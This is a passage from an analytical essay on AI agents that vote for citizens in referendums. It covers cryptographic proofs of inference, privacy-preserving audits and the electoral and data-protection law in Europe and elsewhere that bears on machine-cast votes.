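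Citizens could instead review their agent's votes without receiving a record they can pass on. They might do this in a booth at the town hall, though they would have to travel there. An app could also display a convincing record of a yes or a no vote, so that a screenshot wouldn't prove how the agent had voted. However, a citizen whose agent had made a mistake couldn't prove it. Officials could investigate when hundreds of people complained about the same measure, although an organised group could invent complaints to discredit a result.

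### Proving that the agent followed the profile

Cryptography could let a provider keep a profile hidden and still prove that the agent used it. The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the profile. The code doesn't reveal the profile, but it no longer matches if the provider later substitutes a different profile. The calculation must include a long, secret random number. Otherwise, an attacker could calculate the code for every possible profile and look for a match. A profile of thirty yes/no answers, for example, has only about a billion possible combinations, which a computer can try quickly.

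A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which a provider publishes a commitment to a model's parameters and sends a proof with each answer. The user can then check that the answer came from that model without seeing the parameters.

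For a voting agent, the proof would have to show that the stated model produced the vote inside an encrypted ballot when given the committed profile and the official text of the measure. *NanoZK* (2026) hides the model's parameters and the user's input but makes the output public. A voting agent's output is the vote, so it would have to stay secret too.

Proofs are possible for fairly large models, but they are slow to create. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, an older language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the paper's results for a single run, multiplied by a million.

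| | One vote | A million votes |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the proofs | 388.3 seconds | 12.3 years on one machine |
| Checking the proofs | 2.36 seconds | 27 days on one machine |
| Size of the proofs | 183 kB | 183 GB |

A thousand machines could create the million proofs in four and a half days. Auditors could instead ask for proofs for a random sample of votes, as long as the provider had published every commitment before the auditors chose the sample. If 1% of votes departed from the stated model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such vote, and one machine could produce the 300 proofs in about 32 hours.

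The paper's own, lighter method commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a proof takes 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and contains some of the model's parameters and internal values. The internal values depend on the voter's profile, so this method may not be private enough for voting.

Proofs may be possible for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and that neither the size of a proof nor the time it takes to check grows with the model. Creating the proofs can still be slow. *NanoZK* produces a separate proof for each layer of a model, so many machines can work on the proofs at once.

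*zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead addresses whether a provider trained a model in the way it claims. Its time estimates, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, come from adding up the times for separate operations on artificial data, so they are weaker evidence than a complete training run would be.

A simpler preference model would avoid most of this computation. In the latent-position model, if a measure's sharpness is positive, yes is the more likely vote exactly when the citizen's position t is greater than the measure's position b. The main proof would only have to show that a hidden number, t, is greater than a public one, b, instead of proving a language model's calculation. A language model could still choose b, because that calculation uses no private data and anyone could repeat it. However, the agent would do badly on measures that don't fit the scale.

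Randomness in a model's output lets its provider cheat. If a model votes yes in 30% of runs, a provider that runs it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one yes. The provider could then submit that run with a valid proof. To prevent this, someone other than the provider would have to fix the random numbers in advance.

A commitment can also make coercion easier. Without one, citizens can lie to a vote buyer about their profile. With one, a citizen who reveals the profile and its secret random number lets the buyer check both against the published commitment, rerun the model and learn how the agent voted. Keeping the random number from the citizen prevents this, but someone else then has to store it. Letting citizens secretly override the agent's vote would be a better defence.

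A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular vote from a particular profile, but not that the profile represents the citizen. A wrong vote caused by the mistaken rent control answer would still have a valid proof.

### Auditing groups

Auditors can check whether agents' hidden predictions match volunteers' own choices without opening any ballots. Each volunteer's app would compare the two, and the volunteer would report only whether they matched.

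A survey technique called randomised response would protect volunteers further. Each volunteer privately tosses a coin and reports truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and report a match for heads and a mismatch for tails, whatever the truth. A coercer who sees the report can't tell whether it is true, but the auditors can still estimate the error rate e, because the expected share of reported mismatches is 0.5e + 0.25. If 37.5% of volunteers report a mismatch, the estimated error rate is 25%. At that rate, the auditors need five times as many volunteers as they would with direct answers to get the same margin of error. To separate false-yes from false-no errors, they would also need information about which way people wanted to vote. People who volunteer for such a study probably follow politics more closely than most users.

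Auditors can test an agent without putting anyone's secrecy at risk by giving it profiles of invented citizens, as the Dutch data protection authority did with chatbots. They could change one detail of a profile, such as the citizen's age, and see whether the vote changed, or repeat the tests after an update. These tests can reveal bias and instability, but they can't measure how often an agent is right about real people.

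A dishonest provider might recognise the test profiles and use a better model for them. To guard against this, auditors could test a model the provider had committed to, then demand proofs that the same model cast each vote in a random sample of the real votes.

Group results can still reveal individual votes if the groups are small. If 12 people in a village use agents and all 12 agents vote no, publishing the village's machine-cast total reveals how each person's agent voted. Officials could combine the figures for several villages, but an error confined to one village would then be harder to detect.

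## What does the law say about a vote cast by a machine?

Electoral law mostly assumes that a person decides how to mark each ballot. The closest legal precedent for an AI system that votes for a citizen is therefore proxy voting by another person, which some countries allow and others forbid.

### Proxies and helpers

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, does not rule out voting by proxy. Article 25 guarantees equal suffrage, a secret ballot and "the free expression of the will of the electors". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, applied these conditions to referendums in a 1996 general comment. The committee added that voters must be able to form opinions without manipulative interference, and that they can't waive their protection against being forced to disclose their votes. A signed consent form would therefore not justify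 using an agent that left a citizen open to forced disclosure.

The Venice Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, on constitutional law. Its 2002 electoral code calls for very strict rules on proxy voting and a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) is the equivalent for popular votes. National rules vary widely.

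| Place | Can someone else cast the vote? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | A helper may only carry out a decision that the voter has made and expressed |
| Switzerland, federal votes | At the polling station, if the canton allows it in its own votes | People who can't write may have another voter fill in the ballot on their instructions |
| France | Yes | The proxy must have the right to vote and may hold two proxies, only one of them issued in France |
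| United Kingdom | Yes, for reasons such as absence or disability | The proxy must be eligible to vote and may act for four people, at most two of whom are not overseas or forces voters |
| Texas | No | A helper who marks a ballot without the voter's direction commits an offence |

Software can't meet the French or British conditions because it has no right to vote. A provider whose model voted for a million people would also, in effect, hold a million proxies, which would break the limits on how many one person can hold. Those limits exist to stop anyone from accumulating votes.

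A human proxy could still consult an agent. A French citizen could appoint a friend, who then follows the software's prediction in the voting booth. Officials could not know this had happened. However, the method only works for two citizens at a time, and the friend still has to go to the polling station.

German law is the clearest obstacle to a vote cast by a machine. Section 14 of the Federal Electoral Act requires citizens to vote personally, and allows help only for people who can't read or who have a disability. Under section 107a of the Criminal Code, a helper who casts a vote without a decision expressed by the voter commits electoral fraud. A prediction of how someone would vote isn't an expressed decision, even if it is correct. A standing instruction such as "vote against every increase in fuel tax" comes closer to one, but the voter would have given it before the measure existed.

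Article 282bis of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who systematically collects, fills in or alters ballot papers. It targets people who harvest votes, but it could also apply to a company whose software fills in thousands of ballots. A court would have to decide whether it covers electronic ballots.

Frazier, in *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, imagines a dispute in a US state that lets residents' AI clones vote for them. In its defense, the state cites its constitutional power over the manner of elections, the absence of a federal ban and the use of proxies in colonial America. A losing candidate replies that the founders would not have tolerated a vote without the voter's active involvement. The developers argue that the clone and the voter are the same, so using the clone is like searching online for advice, although someone who searches for advice still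 marks the ballot. Frazier, who teaches law, believes the Constitution prohibits counting any vote that a human didn't explicitly cast, but he presents this as his own interpretation and cites no ruling.

### The German voting-computer judgment

A legislature could change the rules on proxies, but machine-cast votes would still have to satisfy the constitution. A German case about much simpler machines shows how demanding that requirement can be. In the 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap, which stored the votes only electronically. Two voters challenged the election.

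Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that citizens must be able to reliably check the essential steps of voting and counting without expert knowledge. An on-screen confirmation that the machine has registered a vote is not enough. A printed total is not enough either, because it doesn't show whether the software changed any votes. The court was particularly concerned that one error in shared software could affect every machine.

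The government had argued that official testing and secure storage made the machines safe. The court said these precautions can't replace checks by citizens, and that publishing the source code wouldn't help much because only specialists can evaluate it. The court would accept a machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check before casting it, or a scanner that reads ballots marked by hand.

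An agent that only suggests a vote could meet this standard in the same way. The citizen would read "no" on the printed slip and confirm or change it. If the agent votes alone, the slip records only the agent's prediction, and the most important step takes place inside the software.

Whether citizens could check that step depends on the preference model. Anyone can check whether an agent followed an instruction to copy one party's recommendations. With a latent-position model, a citizen could check that their position lies above the measure's, but most people couldn't check how the system estimated either position. No one could check an LLM's calculation by hand. Cryptographic proofs could establish that the provider ran the right model, but citizens would have to trust experts to interpret them, and the court refused to accept that reliance on experts for voting computers.

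The court exempted the secret act of marking the ballot from public scrutiny, so a defender of voting agents could object that nobody has a right to inspect how a citizen makes up their mind. The exemption supports private advice from software, but when the agent votes without consulting anyone, the vote comes from a company's or an authority's calculation rather than a citizen's private decision.

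Postal voting offers a better counterargument. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts weaker public control over postal ballots because they let more people vote, and agents might increase participation too. But postal voters still choose their own votes, and the court allows only limited exceptions.

The judgment binds only German authorities, and it concerned a parliamentary election. It probably also applies to German referendums, because it relies partly on Article 20 of the constitution, which names elections and other votes together. Other countries are less strict. Estonia and Switzerland allow internet voting, although few of their citizens could check the cryptography.

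### European standards for electronic voting

The Council of Europe's Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5 sets non-binding standards for electronic voting in elections and referendums. The standards say that the system must not influence the voter's intention or lead anyone to vote without confirmation. Voters must be able to verify that the vote accurately represents their intention, but the system must not give them proof of how they voted that other people could use.

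An agent that votes without consulting its citizen fails the confirmation requirement by design. It also makes the verification requirement hard to apply, since a citizen who never considered the measure may not have formed an intention that the vote can be checked against.

The Venice Commission's *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) explains that the recommendation also requires independent evaluation before a system is introduced and after significant changes. Retraining a preference model could change thousands of votes, so it should count as a significant change. If so, a model that learned from corrections every week would need weekly evaluations. The practical alternative is to freeze the model before each vote and evaluate it once.

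The declaration itself concerns AI in elections and calls for clear rules on who is accountable for an AI system's decisions, independent audits with public findings, and a way to challenge those decisions before an independent body. These would be a useful basis for a post-vote audit right. But the Venice Commission directs the audit and challenge provisions at election authorities, which it holds to much stricter standards than private designers and providers. Those provisions would clearly cover a state-run agent but might not cover a commercial agent that sends votes to the official system.

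### Political data and automated decisions

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. An AI system's prediction that a citizen would vote no on an abortion measure would therefore need the same protection as the citizen's own answer to a question about abortion.

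Consent must be free, and citizens can withdraw it at any time, so it suits an agent that people switch on themselves. A government that enrolled everyone by default could not rely on consent and would need a specific law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is an exception, but people who consent can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

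It is unclear whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers casting a vote. Typical cases involve an organisation making a decision about a person, such as whether to give them a loan, whereas a voting agent decides on the person's behalf. A single vote also rarely changes the citizen's own circumstances. But the agent uses up the citizen's only vote on that measure, which looks like a legal effect. If Article 22 applies, a human would have to intervene before the count.

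Whether a vote cast by a machine counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR also affects the right to an explanation. Under Article 15, people can get a copy of their data from whoever processes it. If they are subject to such a decision, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice clarified this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it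 to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

The ruling would strengthen a citizen's claim to a counterfactual explanation of an agent's vote, but data protection rights don't entitle the citizen to a full audit. A provider can only give access to data it still has. The GDPR doesn't require it to keep old profiles or models so that a vote can be rerun, and forbids it to keep personal data longer than it needs. Giving citizens a copy of their past votes would also conflict with receipt-freeness.

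Running the agent on the citizen's own phone would protect privacy but could leave nobody obliged to answer a request for an explanation. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the citizen wouldn't owe anyone an explanation. A company that supplied the software without processing the data might not owe one either.

Switzerland's data protection act lets people ask for a human to review an automated decision, unless they expressly agreed to the automation. Someone who switched on a voting agent would probably have given up this right.

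### Does casting a vote count as influencing one?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "voting behaviour" broadly, to include whether people vote as well as which option they choose. Classification depends on the provider's purpose, whether or not the system changes any votes. The examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include AI-based voting advice applications, which can steer users towards a party. A tool that only scans and counts ballots falls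 outside the high-risk category. Neither document gives an example of a system that casts votes.

An agent that works as intended reproduces its citizen's choice, so its provider could deny that it is meant to influence that choice. If the agent also votes without notifying the citizen, the citizen is not directly exposed to its output.

| Degree of delegation | Is the purpose to influence votes? | Is the citizen exposed to the output? |
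|---|---|---|
| Advice | Yes, on the Commission's reasoning | Yes |
| Suggested vote | Probably | Yes |
| Vote unless the citizen objects | Disputed | Yes, if they receive a notice |
| Vote without consultation | Disputed | Apparently not |

On a literal reading, a system could escape the high-risk category by taking more of the decision away from the citizen. A court could avoid this odd result by interpreting the law according to its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62*, the category is meant to address undue outside interference with the right to vote and harm to democracy. An agent that fills in ballots could cause both. Providers would also probably advertise it as a way to increase participation, which fits the Commission's reference to turnout. The purpose-based interpretation seems better, but a legislature that wanted to regulate voting agents shouldn't leave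 the question to a court.

Under other parts of the European Commission draft, a system in this category would stay in it even if its developer added a human confirmation step. Dividing the questionnaire, the prediction and the submission of the vote between connected programs wouldn't change the classification either, because regulators would assess them together. The exemption for minor tasks isn't available to systems that profile people, as a voting agent must. However, a very simple agent could fall outside the Act, because a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring may not count as AI.

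General-purpose assistants are another uncertain case, because a citizen might ask one to fill in an online ballot even though its provider never marketed it for voting. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* interprets the draft guidelines as covering chatbots that lack safeguards against giving voting advice, but says they don't state this rule clearly. The organisation expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

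Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must generally keep the logs for at least six months. At ten votes a year, six months of logs cover about five votes, which is too few for a citizen to judge how accurate the agent is.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to come from the "deployer", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A government that ran voting agents would be a deployer, but a citizen with their own agent would not, so they might have nobody to ask under this article.

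None of the high-risk duties apply yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Voting agents would normally be standalone systems.

Brazil is more restrictive. Its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned all chatbot voting advice in March 2026, Erikson reports. She thinks the ban goes too far because chatbots can make political information more accessible. An agent that goes beyond advice and votes would be hard to reconcile with the ban.

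### From existing rights to an audit right

In the EU, a citizen could already use several rights to investigate an agent's vote, but each leaves a gap.

| What the citizen wants | Existing right | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To see the profile | Access under GDPR Article 15 | A duty to preserve the version used for each vote |
| To correct the profile | Rectification under GDPR Article 16 | Any effect on votes already cast |
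| To learn why the agent voted as it did | Possibly GDPR Article 15 or AI Act Article 86 | Certainty that either applies, and a duty to let someone test the explanation |
| To challenge the result | Complaints under national electoral law | Access to evidence about the agents' errors |

The deadlines for these rights are also mismatched. In Swiss federal votes, citizens must file a complaint within three days of discovering the problem, and no later than three days after the canton officially publishes the results. An organisation usually has 30 days to answer a request for personal data. A citizen who asked for the agent's records the day after a vote could receive them weeks after the deadline for filing a complaint.

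A statute creating a post-vote audit right would therefore have to specify:

1. Which measures agents may vote on, whether citizens must confirm each vote, and when their permission expires.
2. Whether a citizen's silence means abstention or consent, and how a vote they cast themselves overrides the agent's.
3. What the audit record contains, how long the provider must keep it, and when the provider must delete it.
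4. Who may see each part of the record. Citizens might be able to inspect their own without taking a copy, while auditors receive only the data they need.
5. When the model and its instructions must stop changing before a vote, and who may approve an emergency fix.
6. How an independent auditor can rerun a vote and test the explanation for it.
7. Who measures the false-yes and false-no rates, and what difference between them would force agents to ask citizens instead of voting.
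8. Deadlines for notices, corrections and complaints that leave enough time to obtain the evidence.
9. Who pays when an agent malfunctions, especially if one company supplies the model and another sends the vote.
10. How strong the evidence of distortion must be before a court orders a new vote.

In its 2009 judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature itself must decide whether to permit voting machines and set the basic conditions for their use, though a ministry may regulate the details. By the same reasoning, the rules on consent, silence, secrecy and new votes belong in the statute. A regulator could settle the format of the audit record and update the tests as the technology changes.

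The last item on the list is especially difficult because courts are reluctant to annul votes. The German judges found the use of the Nedap machines unconstitutional but let the 2005 election stand, since there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them. A court might similarly uphold a referendum in which agents had voted unlawfully if nobody could show that they had changed the result.

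In 2019, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled a 2016 vote in which 50.8% of voters had rejected an initiative against higher taxes on married couples. The government had told voters that the higher taxes affected about 80,000 two-earner couples, but the correct figure was around 454,000. The court considered the error serious and the result close enough that the misinformation could have changed it. The new vote never took place because the sponsors withdrew the initiative.
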